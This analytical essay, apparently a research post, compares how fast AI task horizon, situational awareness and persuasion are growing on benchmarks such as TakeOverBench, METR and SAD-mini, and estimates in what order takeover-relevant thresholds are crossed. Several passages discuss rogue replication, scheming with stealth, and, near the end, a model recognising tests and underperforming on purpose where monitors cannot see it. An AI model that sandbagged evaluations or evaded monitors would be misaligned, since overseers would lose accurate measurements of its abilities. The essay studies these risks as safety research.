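TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* shows progress on the dangerous capabilities it lists as percentages, so it has to define what task horizon counts as 100%. It first set 0% at zero hours and 100% at eight hours, which gave Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a score of 60%. When PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory announced the site, a commenter objected that METR considered 40 hours a working lower bound for the autonomy a takeover would need. The person who had collected the site's data agreed that eight hours was somewhat arbitrary. On 29 January 2026 the site switched to 40 hours, and the score for the same horizon became 12%.

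The new figure is a judgement too. A later comment called 40 hours an initial guess at a warning threshold. One consideration was that people can't really start viable companies with plans that take only about a week.

This choice of scale is enough to reverse a ranking. GPT-4's four-minute horizon scores about 1% on the old eight-hour scale and close to zero on the new 40-hour scale. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, task horizon gained 59 points on the eight-hour scale and 12 on the 40-hour scale. SAD-mini, the short version of the Situational Awareness Dataset, rose by 24 points between the same two models. Task horizon therefore grew more than twice as fast as situational awareness on the eight-hour scale, but half as fast on the 40-hour scale.

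The required success rate matters as much. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* quotes METR's original 80% horizon for the model as 27 minutes, which would have scored 6% on the eight-hour scale and 1% on the 40-hour scale.

For persuasion, TakeOverBench uses the codeword game MakeMeSay, in which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 60%. By April 2026 the persuasion entry had gone 13 months without a new result, so its flat line reflects missing data, not a lack of progress. Scores also depend on the opponent and the rules. In xAI's version, the newer Grok 4 won 13% of the time.

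The site's projections also assume that results follow an S-shaped curve on tests with a maximum score and grow exponentially on tests without one. Projected situational awareness therefore has to level off, while projected task horizon never does. Past results can't show whether this assumption is right, even for one ability. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable curves to METR's data. All four fitted equally well and gave similar values for the past, but their forecasts differed widely.

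### Growth in each test's own unit

GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 have results for both task horizon and SAD-mini, which makes them the best pair for comparing these two abilities. But METR tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4, while the SAD-mini score is for the June version, so the comparison covers 32 months for task horizon and 29 for SAD-mini.

The task horizon grew 73-fold, from 4 minutes to 293. That is 6.2 doublings, or one every 5.2 months, which is about 4.9-fold growth a year. The doubling time would be 6.1 months if Opus 4.5's horizon were at the lower end of its 95% interval, and 4.4 months if it were at the upper end.

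The choice of tasks has a similar effect. When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, according to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. That raises the implied growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year.

Scores on SAD-mini rose from 61% to 85%, or about 10 points a year. The share of right answers grew by about 14% a year, while the share of wrong answers fell by about 32% a year, halving every 21 months. Both rates describe the same scores, so even within one test, the percentage rate of improvement depends on whether right or wrong answers are counted.

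No data series tracks persuasion by model release date. The best available estimate, worked out below, is that larger models add about 1.1 points a year. That is 13% of the 8.6-point effect measured for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. At that pace, the effect would take nearly eight years to double.

Task horizon is growing by far the fastest on these figures, but mainly because it is measured in hours. Lewis points out that the share of METR's tasks that models pass has risen nearly linearly with the logarithm of their horizons, by about 6 percentage points per doubling. That amounts to about 37 points from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, or 14 a year. In percentage points, the unit SAD-mini uses, task horizon's lead shrinks to 14 points a year against 10 for SAD-mini.

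The 6 points per doubling come from how METR built its task collection. The tasks range from one second to 30 hours, a span of nearly 17 doublings. If they were spread evenly across those doublings, each doubling would cover about 6% of the tasks. On a collection spanning half as many doublings, the same models would gain twice as many points per doubling, as long as their horizons stayed within its range.

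### Log-odds per year

Percentage points also overstate progress in the middle of a test's scoring range and understate it near the top. Log-odds are a standard correction. A rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to the log-odds, about as much as a rise from 90% to 93%.

*growth per year = (log-odds at the end − log-odds at the start) ÷ years*

In AISI's tests, success on software tasks that take people at least an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. Using 5% and 40% as the rates, the log-odds of success rose from −2.94 to −0.41, a gain of 2.5 in about 20 months, or 1.5 a year. The true gain was probably larger, because the first rate was below 5% and the second was above 40%.

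METR's horizons can be converted as well. If the success curves of two models have the same slope, their log-odds differ by the same amount on tasks of every length:

*gain in log-odds = slope × ln(new horizon ÷ old horizon)*

Assuming a common slope is reasonable, because when METR tested different curves on held-out tasks, giving every model the same slope predicted success better than fitting a separate slope for each. The natural logarithm of 73 is 4.3, and METR's slopes mostly lie between about 0.6 and 1. The log-odds therefore rose by 1.0 to 1.6 a year from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, which is consistent with AISI's figure.

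SAD-mini scores rose from 0.45 to 1.73 in log-odds, or 0.5 a year. They rose at the same pace in the 15 months before OpenAI's o1-preview and the 14 months after it. They therefore show no sign of the speed-up METR sees around that time, but three scores are too few to rule one out.

Part of the gap between 1.5 and 0.5 comes from guessing, which raises scores on multiple-choice questions but not on an hour of programming. The usual correction is:

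*corrected score = (score − chance score) ÷ (100% − chance score)*

TakeOverBench doesn't list a chance score for SAD-mini, so the table shows results for two possible values. The last row also uses 95% as the highest possible score, on the assumption that one question in 20 is faulty.

| Assumption about SAD-mini | GPT-4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Log-odds per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61% | 85% | 0.5 |
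| Guessing gets a quarter right | 48% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Guessing gets half right | 22% | 70% | 0.9 |
| Guessing gets half right, 5% of questions faulty | 24% | 78% | 1.0 |

Even under the most generous assumptions, SAD-mini's growth rate only reaches the bottom of METR's range. Task horizon is still growing faster than situational awareness when both are measured in log-odds of success on whole tasks.

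### Whole tasks and single steps

That comparison is between long tasks and single answers. Lewis suggests treating a long task as a series of small actions that all have to succeed. Small improvements in each action would then produce large improvements on the whole task.

Suppose a task has 100 equally hard steps and an agent has no chance to repair a mistake. To succeed 5% of the time, the agent must get each step right 97.0% of the time. To succeed 40% of the time, it must get each step right 99.1% of the time. Between these two levels, the log-odds of success rise by 2.5 for the whole task but only 1.2 for a single step. Over AISI's 20 months, that is 1.5 a year for the whole task and 0.7 a year for a single step. A 1,000-step task gives almost the same result.

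Applying this method to METR's curves for one-hour tasks gives 0.6 to 1.0 a year for the period from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. SAD-mini's range is 0.5 to 1.0, so we can no longer tell which of the two abilities is growing faster.

This model is rough, because real agents repair mistakes and some steps are much harder than others, but it still shows where much of task horizon's lead comes from. Models may have improved at about the same rate per decision on software work and on questions about themselves, with the length of the software tasks magnifying the gain. Whole-task results matter to someone who wants a finished program, but anyone asking whether training improves one ability more than another has good reason to compare single steps.

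The choice of test matters even more for situational awareness. In published results, awareness of being tested rose by 1.3 in log-odds from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra within months in OpenAI's simulated coding work, but fell by 1.4 from a version of GPT-5.5 to Sol in Apollo Research's tests. Each comparison has only two data points, too few to project over a year. Doing so would make situational awareness by far the fastest-growing ability based on OpenAI's results, and would make it collapse based on Apollo's.

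Most persuasion results can't be converted to log-odds because they are average ratings, and an average rating of 60 out of 100 isn't a 60% success rate. Google's tests do report odds, but the differences between Gemini models are too uncertain to rank persuasion against the other two trends.

### Points of opinion per year

The effect of larger models on persuasion can be estimated in two steps. Hackenburg and colleagues found a gain of 1.59 points for every tenfold increase in pre-training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The logarithm of 5 to base 10 is 0.7, so a year brings 0.7 of a tenfold increase:

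*1.59 × 0.7 = 1.1 points a year*

Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold a year for compute growth. For AI models of all kinds since 2010, it estimates growth of 4.4-fold a year. The table shows how much the assumptions matter.

| Gain per tenfold compute | Compute growth per year | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.59 (all models) | 5-fold | 1.1 |
| 1.59 (all models) | 4.4-fold | 1.0 |
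| 1.83 (identical post-training) | 5-fold | 1.3 |
| 0.32 (developers' own post-training) | 5-fold | 0.2 |
| 1.07 (low end for all models) | 4-fold | 0.6 |
| 2.13 (high end for all models) | 6-fold | 1.7 |

The estimate is similar for actual models. Training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations, and training Grok 4, the largest run that Epoch AI lists, took about 5 × 10²⁶. The predicted gain from that 24-fold increase over 28 months is 2.2 points, or 0.9 a year. But the estimate describes an average and can be badly wrong for a particular model. Grok 4, for example, was the least persuasive of four leading models in November 2025.

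The sum may also be somewhat too high, because it combines the effect of pre-training compute with the growth of total training compute. If developers have put a growing share of their compute into post-training, pre-training compute has grown less than fivefold.

Post-training also increases persuasion, separately from model size, but the evidence on how fast is much weaker. The clearest example is the 3.5-point gain between the two versions of GPT-4o. If developers repeated that improvement every eight months, post-training alone would add about 5.5 points a year, five times the estimate for model size.

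Later results suggest that they haven't. At 5.5 points a year, AI's effect would have grown from the newer GPT-4o's 11.8 points to 16 or 17 by early 2026. In the experiments against debaters and canvassers, run between October 2025 and May 2026, it was about 13 or 14. The comparison is loose because the issues and control groups were different, but an increase of one or two points is closer to the pace expected from size alone.

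### Distance to a human baseline

Human performance provides a reference point outside the tests. METR mostly uses people to time its tasks, but it also recorded how often they failed. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses those failures to calculate a horizon for METR's contractors of 98 minutes, the task length at which they had an even chance of success. GPT-4's horizon was a twenty-fifth of that, GPT-5's was 137 minutes on the same version of the tasks, and Opus 4.5's was about three times the contractors'.

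The comparison probably overstates the models' abilities, because METR's contractors had little incentive to finish the long tasks. It also gives no new information about speed, since dividing every horizon by 98 minutes leaves the doubling time at 5.2 months.

The same analysis proposes a measure that does change the speed. It defines a model's human-relative horizon as the longest task on which the model is still more reliable than the contractors. This is where the two success curves cross:

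*log₂ of the crossing point = (model's intercept − human intercept) ÷ (model's slope − human slope)*

Here the slope is the fall in log-odds for each doubling of task length, and the intercept is the log-odds on a one-minute task. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, while the ordinary 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

The measure is unreliable when the human and model curves are nearly parallel, because the formula then divides by almost zero. With slopes of 0.38 for humans and 0.40 for Opus 4.5, it gives Opus 4.5 a human-relative horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The analysis includes a warning against taking this number seriously. If better-motivated people had completed half of the 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22% that the fitted curve implies, the same model's horizon would be 36 minutes, slightly below the 39 minutes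 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A growth rate calculated from such a sensitive quantity isn't a good basis for comparing abilities.

A more stable approach is to measure how long AI takes to cover the gap between two groups of people. Outside contractors and the maintainers of METR's own software differ in speed by a factor of 5 to 18, or 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. At one doubling every 5.2 months, AI covers that gap in 12 to 22 months.

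In persuasion, coached elite debaters outperformed randomly chosen online workers by 5 points (9.7 against 4.7). Models would take about four and a half years to gain 5 points from size alone. At the pace of the GPT-4o update, they would take about 11 months, slightly less than the shortest estimate for software work.

Both gaps reflect more than skill. The maintainers were faster largely because they knew the code, and the online workers were paid far less than the professional canvassers and may not have tried very hard. But because the gaps are between real groups of people, they at least have some meaning outside the test.

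SAD-mini has no comparable pair of human scores. The closest human comparison for situational awareness tests how well humans and models tell test transcripts from real ones. It covers only one date, so it shows that a gap remains but not how fast models are closing it.

### Which rankings survive

The table brings the calculations together. Persuasion appears only where its results can be converted.

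| Yardstick | Task horizon | Situational awareness (SAD-mini) | Persuasion | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative growth in own unit | 4.9-fold a year | 14% a year | 13% a year from size | Task horizon |
| TakeOverBench, 8 hours = 100% | 59 points in 32 months | 24 points in 29 months | No new data | Task horizon |
| TakeOverBench, 40 hours = 100% | 12 points in 32 months | 24 points in 29 months | No new data | Situational awareness |
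| Share of tasks or questions right | 14 points a year | 10 points a year | – | Task horizon |
| Log-odds on whole tasks | 1.0 to 1.6 a year | 0.5 to 1.0 a year | – | Task horizon |
| Log-odds on single steps | 0.6 to 1.0 a year | 0.5 to 1.0 a year | – | Too close to call |
| Time to cross a human skill gap | 12 to 22 months | – | 4.5 years from size, 11 months at the GPT-4o pace | Depends on post-training |

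Persuasion from larger models alone grows more slowly than task horizon on the two yardsticks that cover both. Even at 1.7 points a year, the highest estimate in the compute table, persuasion would take three years to cross the human skill gap, while task horizon would take less than two. The order would change only if post-training repeatedly produced gains as large as GPT-4o's.

Task horizon's lead over situational awareness is less secure. The lead remains after correcting for guessing and faulty questions, and task horizon is still well ahead in relative growth at the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.5. But the lead may disappear when single steps are measured instead of whole tasks, and it depends on using SAD-mini to represent situational awareness.

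Situational awareness and persuasion can hardly be ranked against each other, because their relative growth rates of 14% and 13% a year are nearly the same and both depend on the starting point. For example, if the starting point is GPT-4's 48% on SAD-mini after correcting for guessing, situational awareness grew by 23% a year instead of 14%.

### Is every common scale arbitrary?

Lewis argues that comparisons of this kind can't really be settled, because none of the units has equal steps. If one person gets six questions right in a mathematics test and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. The scores rank the two people but give little information about the distance between them, and claims about speed depend on such distances.

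Lewis shows that measuring ability in hours leads to an odd conclusion, even though hours seem to avoid this problem. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, had one of 719 minutes. If ability were proportional to minutes, that single update would be a bigger advance than all progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

Lewis's explanation is that human working time rises exponentially as tasks get harder. A mathematics problem that takes a doctoral student an hour might take an educated adult weeks of studying textbooks, though few people would call the student hundreds of times more able. The logarithm of the horizon would then be the better measure of ability, and it grows linearly. The exponential growth in METR's chart would reflect the relationship between difficulty and human working time at least as much as anything particular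 to AI.

Lewis finds only a loose link between a model's task horizon and its value to employers, even though employers pay for hours and twice the horizon might therefore seem worth roughly twice as much. As horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, METR's studies of working programmers first found that AI slowed them down by about 20% and later found, with many caveats, that it sped them up by up to 20%.

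Methods that place many benchmarks on one scale offer a more serious answer. The index that Epoch AI publishes, the Epoch Capabilities Index, models every score with one formula, which Lewis gives as:

*score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))*

*C* is the model's general ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI estimates all of these together from about 200 models and 50 benchmarks. Each model can be run on only some of the benchmarks, as long as there is enough overlap between models. This lets easy old benchmarks and hard new ones form a single series, which no one benchmark could cover without saturating. On this index, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering.

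The index's zero and the size of one point are arbitrary, as in Celsius, but this doesn't affect comparisons between one year's progress and another's. The shape of the curve is also an assumption, though Lewis concedes that changing it would not alter the broad picture much. Ranks have a correlation of about 0.97 with the original index values.

Nguyen and Fithian found that their ability estimates closely match METR's horizons. This further suggests that the logarithm of the horizon is a fairly reliable scale for software ability, at least on METR's tasks.

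Lewis's more damaging point is that the speed-up both Epoch AI and METR found in 2024 could partly be a distortion shared by their benchmarks. Researchers design new tests to separate the current best models, and tests released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's collection may have a similar break where very short tasks give way to longer ones. Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive, and the explanation would also have to account for the faster recent growth on AISI's hacking tasks.

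Log-odds growth is hard to compare between abilities because it depends partly on the test. Under the index formula, a test's log-odds grow each year by *a*, which measures how sharply the test separates models, multiplied by the growth in *C*. If hour-long software tasks separate models twice as sharply as SAD-mini questions do, their log-odds will rise twice as fast even if a single general ability drives both. The difference between growth of 1.0 to 1.6 a year and growth of 0.5 to 1.0 a year could therefore come entirely from *a*.

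Adding tests of situational awareness and persuasion to such an index wouldn't show whether one ability is outpacing another, because it is built on the assumption that one general ability explains all the scores. That assumption also fits these two abilities poorly, since DeepSeek R1 did badly on SAD-mini and Grok 4 was a weak persuader despite their strong results elsewhere. Measuring the abilities separately would take three indices, each with its own arbitrary unit.

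*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking specific milestones instead of a single overall number. Milestones help here because stretching or squeezing a scale changes every growth rate on it but not the order of individual results. Opus 4.5 passed the 98-minute mark of METR's contractors whether the scale is minutes, logarithms or log-odds. AI also had a larger average effect than the coached debaters, although a rescaling that keeps each participant's opinions in order could still reverse the order of the averages. The date on which a model first overtakes a given group of people therefore depends much less on the choice of unit than any of the speeds in the table do.

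## In what order do the data suggest the abilities arrive?

By modest standards, persuasion arrived first, then recognising tests, then completing a working day of software tasks. By stricter standards, long software tasks probably come first. Some of the dates are too uncertain to put in order.

### Why an order needs thresholds

The fastest-growing ability need not reach its threshold first, and moving the thresholds can reverse the order. Take two invented abilities:

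- The fast one is at a sixteenth of its threshold and doubles every 4 months. It needs 4 doublings, or 16 months.
- The slow one is at half its threshold and doubles every 12 months. It needs 1 doubling, or 12 months.

The slow ability arrives first. If both thresholds were four times as high, each ability would need two more doublings, and the fast one would arrive first, after 24 months, while the slow one would take 36. If both thresholds were only about 41% higher, the two abilities would arrive together at 18 months. People who agree on every measurement can therefore disagree about the order if they set different thresholds.

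### What the published thresholds are based on

METR watches for two developments that it thinks would make an AI takeover much more plausible. One is AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold. The other, which METR calls rogue replication, is AI that can, without human help, acquire resources, keep them and avoid being shut down. The 40-hour task horizon that TakeOverBench adopted was METR's initial guess at a warning level for both.

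In November 2025, METR explained in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max why even a 20-hour horizon would not be enough. People usually have to read and correct what an agent produces. If this takes a share *s* of the time they would have needed to do the work themselves, then:

*largest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ s*

If people spend 20% of the original task time checking an agent's work, the speed-up can be at most fivefold, or tenfold if they spend 10%. METR expects detailed checking of code to take more than 10%, at least in some areas. A speed-up of more than tenfold would therefore require agents reliable enough for people to skip most of the checking, and a 50% success rate is far too low for that.

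Rogue replication would require an agent to hide from police and fraud investigators while running a complicated operation. METR noted that earlier agents could solve many hour-long programming problems and still make catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets a threshold for situational awareness combined with stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches the threshold when Google DeepMind can no longer rule out that, without extra safeguards, the model could significantly undermine human control. Because the definition depends on what Google can rule out, a model could reach the threshold only because the tests had become less informative.

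The tests behind this threshold come from *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), which combines the eleven situational awareness challenges with five tests of stealth. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues argue that a model needs both abilities to scheme successfully, meaning to knowingly and secretly pursue aims that conflict with its developer's. A model that fails the tests is therefore almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming, though one that passes might also be unable to. None of the models they tested showed a concerning level of either ability.

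Google's critical level for persuasion is called harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in specified high-stakes settings, to the point where one could reasonably expect additional severe harm. Google calls this level exploratory and sets no threshold in opinion points. A 13-point shift on ordinary British policies doesn't show whether a model has reached it, because the conversations had low stakes and the outcomes measured were mostly opinions.

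Google uses tracked levels for significant risks and critical levels for severe ones. Situational awareness has only a tracked level and manipulation only a critical one, so if a Gemini model reached the situational awareness level first, that would be partly because its threshold is lower.

A model reaches Google's first critical level for AI research if people have used it to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. It reaches the second if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. Neither level is defined in hours of work.

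The thresholds are recent, so nobody can check a long record of models against them. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced the manipulation level in September 2025, and Google added the tracked levels seven months later.

Comparing models with human experts seems fairer, and by that standard software work came first. GPT-5 passed the 98-minute horizon of METR's contractors in August 2025. The experiments in which AI beat elite debaters began that October. In a 2025 comparison, people were still better than the best model at telling tests from real use. However, the bar was much higher for persuasion than for software work, because some of the debaters were world champions, while METR's contractors had little incentive to finish long tasks.

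### Forecasts that can now be checked

On 25 October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in a post that AI would surpass people at persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and added that this might lead to some very strange outcomes. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post. Altman did not explain what those outcomes might be, according to Fox News' *Artificial intelligence can minimize hackers' damage to critical infrastructure*.

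Part of the prediction is true by definition. If general intelligence includes persuasion, AI can't become superhuman at everything before it becomes superhuman at persuading people. The prediction could then be wrong only in saying that superhuman persuasion will come "well before" superhuman general intelligence.

So far events have gone in the order Altman expected. AI out-persuades elite debaters in text conversations but is still worse than people at some ordinary professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of six models met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its own employees. The length of the gap is unknown because the second event hasn't happened. The prediction looks weaker if "superhuman" means having better arguments, since AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the AI wrote at their speed and length. Altman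 did not compare persuasion with long tasks or situational awareness, so his post doesn't show which of those two comes first.

Forecasts of task horizon have mostly been too low. In its November 2025 evaluation, METR estimated the longest horizon that OpenAI's models might reach by April 2026. It generated many plausible growth rates and starting points from its data, and assumed that OpenAI might have similar models about 60 days before releasing them. As its estimate, it chose 13 hours 25 minutes, a value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded.

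OpenAI's models may well have stayed below that. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in June, had a horizon of 11.3 hours under METR's usual scoring rule. But The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours when METR tested an early version in March. As a limit for the whole industry, METR's figure would have been wrong within about four months. METR changed its task collection in between, so the comparison isn't exact.

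Cotra made a similar error in January 2026, giving only a one-in-five chance that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be below about 15 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours the next month. gentic.news, relying on a social media post, reports that the best forecasters expected 80% horizons of 3 to 4 hours by the end of 2026 and that Claude Mythos reached that range in late May. This evidence is weak, but it also suggests that forecasters underestimated growth. A forecaster who underestimates the growth of one ability will also place it too late in the order.

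### The crossings so far

The table uses modest thresholds and gives the date of the first clear evidence for each.

| Threshold | Ability | Evidence and date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes arguments about as persuasive as people's | Persuasion | Claude 3 Opus, April 2024 | Single messages on unfamiliar topics |
| Recognises tests fairly reliably | Situational awareness | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025; Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | People did better in 2025; no false-alarm rate for Opus 4.6 |
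| Has even odds on an eight-hour software task | Task horizon | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | The 95% interval starts at 5.3 hours |
| Changes opinions more than coached elite debaters | Persuasion | Several models, October 2025 to May 2026 | No lead at equal speed and length |

Persuasion comes first in this table if the model only has to match ordinary writers, and last if it has to beat champions. In spring 2024, when Claude 3 Opus matched human writers, the longest software tasks that the best models could complete half the time were ones that take people only about five minutes.

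The dates are also imprecise. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is 10.4 hours, so a model may have passed the eight-hour mark as early as November 2025. The lower end for Mythos Preview is 8.5 hours, so a model had very probably passed it by March 2026. For persuasion, the range runs from March 2025, when a loose comparison with an earlier British experiment suggests GPT-4o may have been ahead of the debaters, to May 2026, when the last of the new experiments ended. The eight-hour range lies entirely inside the persuasion range, so the data don't show whether AI beat expert persuaders before or after it first completed a day of software work.

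### What happens with stricter thresholds

| Stricter threshold | Ability | State in the second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds on 40-hour software tasks | Task horizon | Probably reached |
| 80% success on eight-hour tasks from real AI research | Task horizon | Far from reached inside OpenAI and Google |
| AI researchers work more than ten times as fast | Task horizon, among other abilities | Apparently not reached |
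| Google's level for stealth and situational awareness | Situational awareness | Gemini 3.7 Flash was below it in August |
| Google's level for harmful manipulation | Persuasion | Gemini 3.7 Flash was below the alert threshold in August |

Task horizon comes first, because its 40-hour threshold is the only one in the table that a model has probably reached. In November 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an earlier version of it failed all ten attempts at two programming tasks that METR thought would take people more than 20 hours. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites Anthropic's system card as reporting that, the following spring, Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. The post extrapolates a 50% horizon of 87 hours for the model, well above the 55 hours at the top of METR's interval.

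Two successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 10% to 99%, so those tasks can't establish a 40-hour horizon on their own. Better evidence comes from November, when GPT-6 Astra reportedly reached a horizon of about a working week on METR's longer tasks. Faisal notes that most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. If METR's researchers guessed too high on average, the true date for reaching a 40-hour horizon would be later.

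Requiring more reliability also delays the crossing. A model's 80% horizon has typically been four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon, a gap of 2.0 to 2.6 doublings. At METR's recent rate of one doubling every 131 days, the 80% crossing would come 9 to 11 months after the 50% one. For Opus 4.6, whose success curve is unusually flat, the delay would be more than 14 months.

The order changes most when autonomy is measured on real work. According to Faisal, Naam's analysis gives horizons at 80% success of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. An eight-hour horizon is 53 times the Google figure and 30 times the OpenAI figure, or five to six doublings away. That would take about two years even at METR's rate, and Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon is growing much more slowly than METR's trend. Naam discusses the objection that tasks nobody could have completed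 may have lowered these figures. Still, someone who takes autonomy to mean being a dependable colleague in an AI company would place it well after persuasion.

The evidence on faster AI research is mixed. Newsroom America reports that METR thinks AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, but the published study is heavily redacted. This figure can't be compared directly with METR's tenfold threshold, because the figure is for overall progress and the threshold is for researchers' speed. If a doubling counts as "substantially" faster, though, a company in that position would meet Google's first critical level for AI research. METR (2026) considers Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step forward on tasks whose results can be checked, but thinks it unlikely that the model can fully automate AI research.

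A higher threshold delays persuasion the most, by years, compared with months for task horizon. Suppose the threshold were twice the effect of the coached debaters, or 19.4 points. AI is at 13 or 14 points today and would need another five or six years to reach it at the roughly 1.1 points a year expected from larger models. Better post-training could shorten that time, as the jump between two versions of GPT-4o suggests, but people's limited time and existing views may make so large an effect impossible.

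### Two explanations of the order

One explanation is that persuasion really did come first and autonomy is now overtaking it. Language models learned from huge amounts of human argument, and they can write a short persuasive message without having to remember earlier failures or recover from mistakes, as long tasks require. Models improved rapidly at long tasks once developers began to train reasoning models with rewards. Between early 2025 and early 2026, the best task horizon grew from about one hour to about twelve, while AI's persuasive effect in the British experiments rose by only a point or two.

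The other explanation is that all three abilities follow general capability. In the formula behind Epoch AI's index, a model has an even chance of success when its general ability *C* equals the difficulty *D* of the test. If one rising *C* drives everything, then:

*order of arrival = order of the difficulties, from lowest to highest*

Whoever sets the thresholds could make any of the three abilities arrive first by choosing an easy threshold for it and hard ones for the others. On this view, models matched a paid amateur's short essay before they beat a champion because matching the essay was easier.

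The second explanation accounts better for the order in the table of crossings, where persuasion appears at both ends. But it doesn't explain DeepSeek R1's poor self-knowledge, Grok 4's weak persuasion or the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o. A developer's emphasis in post-training can evidently speed up or delay an ability, so the order may differ between companies.

The most reasonable reading combines parts of both. General capability raises all three abilities, and most of the order so far depends on where the thresholds lie. From now on, task horizon will usually be the first to reach a higher threshold, because it is the only one of the three whose measured level still doubles several times a year.

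Testing the explanations properly would require scores for the same models on all three abilities. If general capability explained nearly everything, the models would rank in about the same order on each. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the few models with results of some kind on all three, passed a modest threshold on each within months of its release. It had a 12-hour task horizon, identified 80% of the tests in AISI's experiment and raised about three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

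### Dangers that need several abilities at once

Some dangers require only one ability from the model, because people with bad intentions can supply whatever else is needed. A propaganda campaign, for example, can use a persuasive chatbot that can't write software or recognise a test. For such dangers, the relevant date is when the first ability reaches its threshold.

Other dangers need several abilities in the same system. Google's threshold requires situational awareness and stealth together, and rogue replication would probably need long-term planning, the ability to notice investigators and some skill at deceiving people. For these:

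*date of the danger = latest of the dates on which the necessary abilities arrive*

Progress in an ability that has already passed its threshold doesn't bring such a danger closer, unless strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. That would matter for an AI with a 40-hour task horizon. A commenter on TakeOverBench's launch thought an AI with a horizon that short could run a viable business and keep evading detection only if it used advantages that people lack and had overcome many of its present weaknesses.

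The two explanations of the order imply different average dates for having both abilities and different chances of a warning. Suppose each of two necessary abilities is equally likely to arrive in 2027 or 2029, so the average date for each is 2028. If they develop independently, both arrive in 2027 only a quarter of the time, and the average date for having both is midway between 2028 and 2029. There is also an even chance that one arrives two years before the other and serves as a warning. If general capability drives both, they arrive together, on average in 2028, and neither gives advance warning of the other.

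Situational awareness can hide when the other abilities arrive. METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily tell when it was taking one of METR's tests, so the model could in principle have failed on purpose. An AI monitor flagged 7 of 51 transcripts for possible deliberate underperformance, but human reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. The monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples, so it would probably have found frequent deliberate underperformance that showed in the model's reasoning. It would have missed any that the model didn't write down.

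By June 2026, METR (2026) was reporting substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. A model that recognises tests and hides its abilities could pass the threshold for autonomy or persuasion before measurements showed it.
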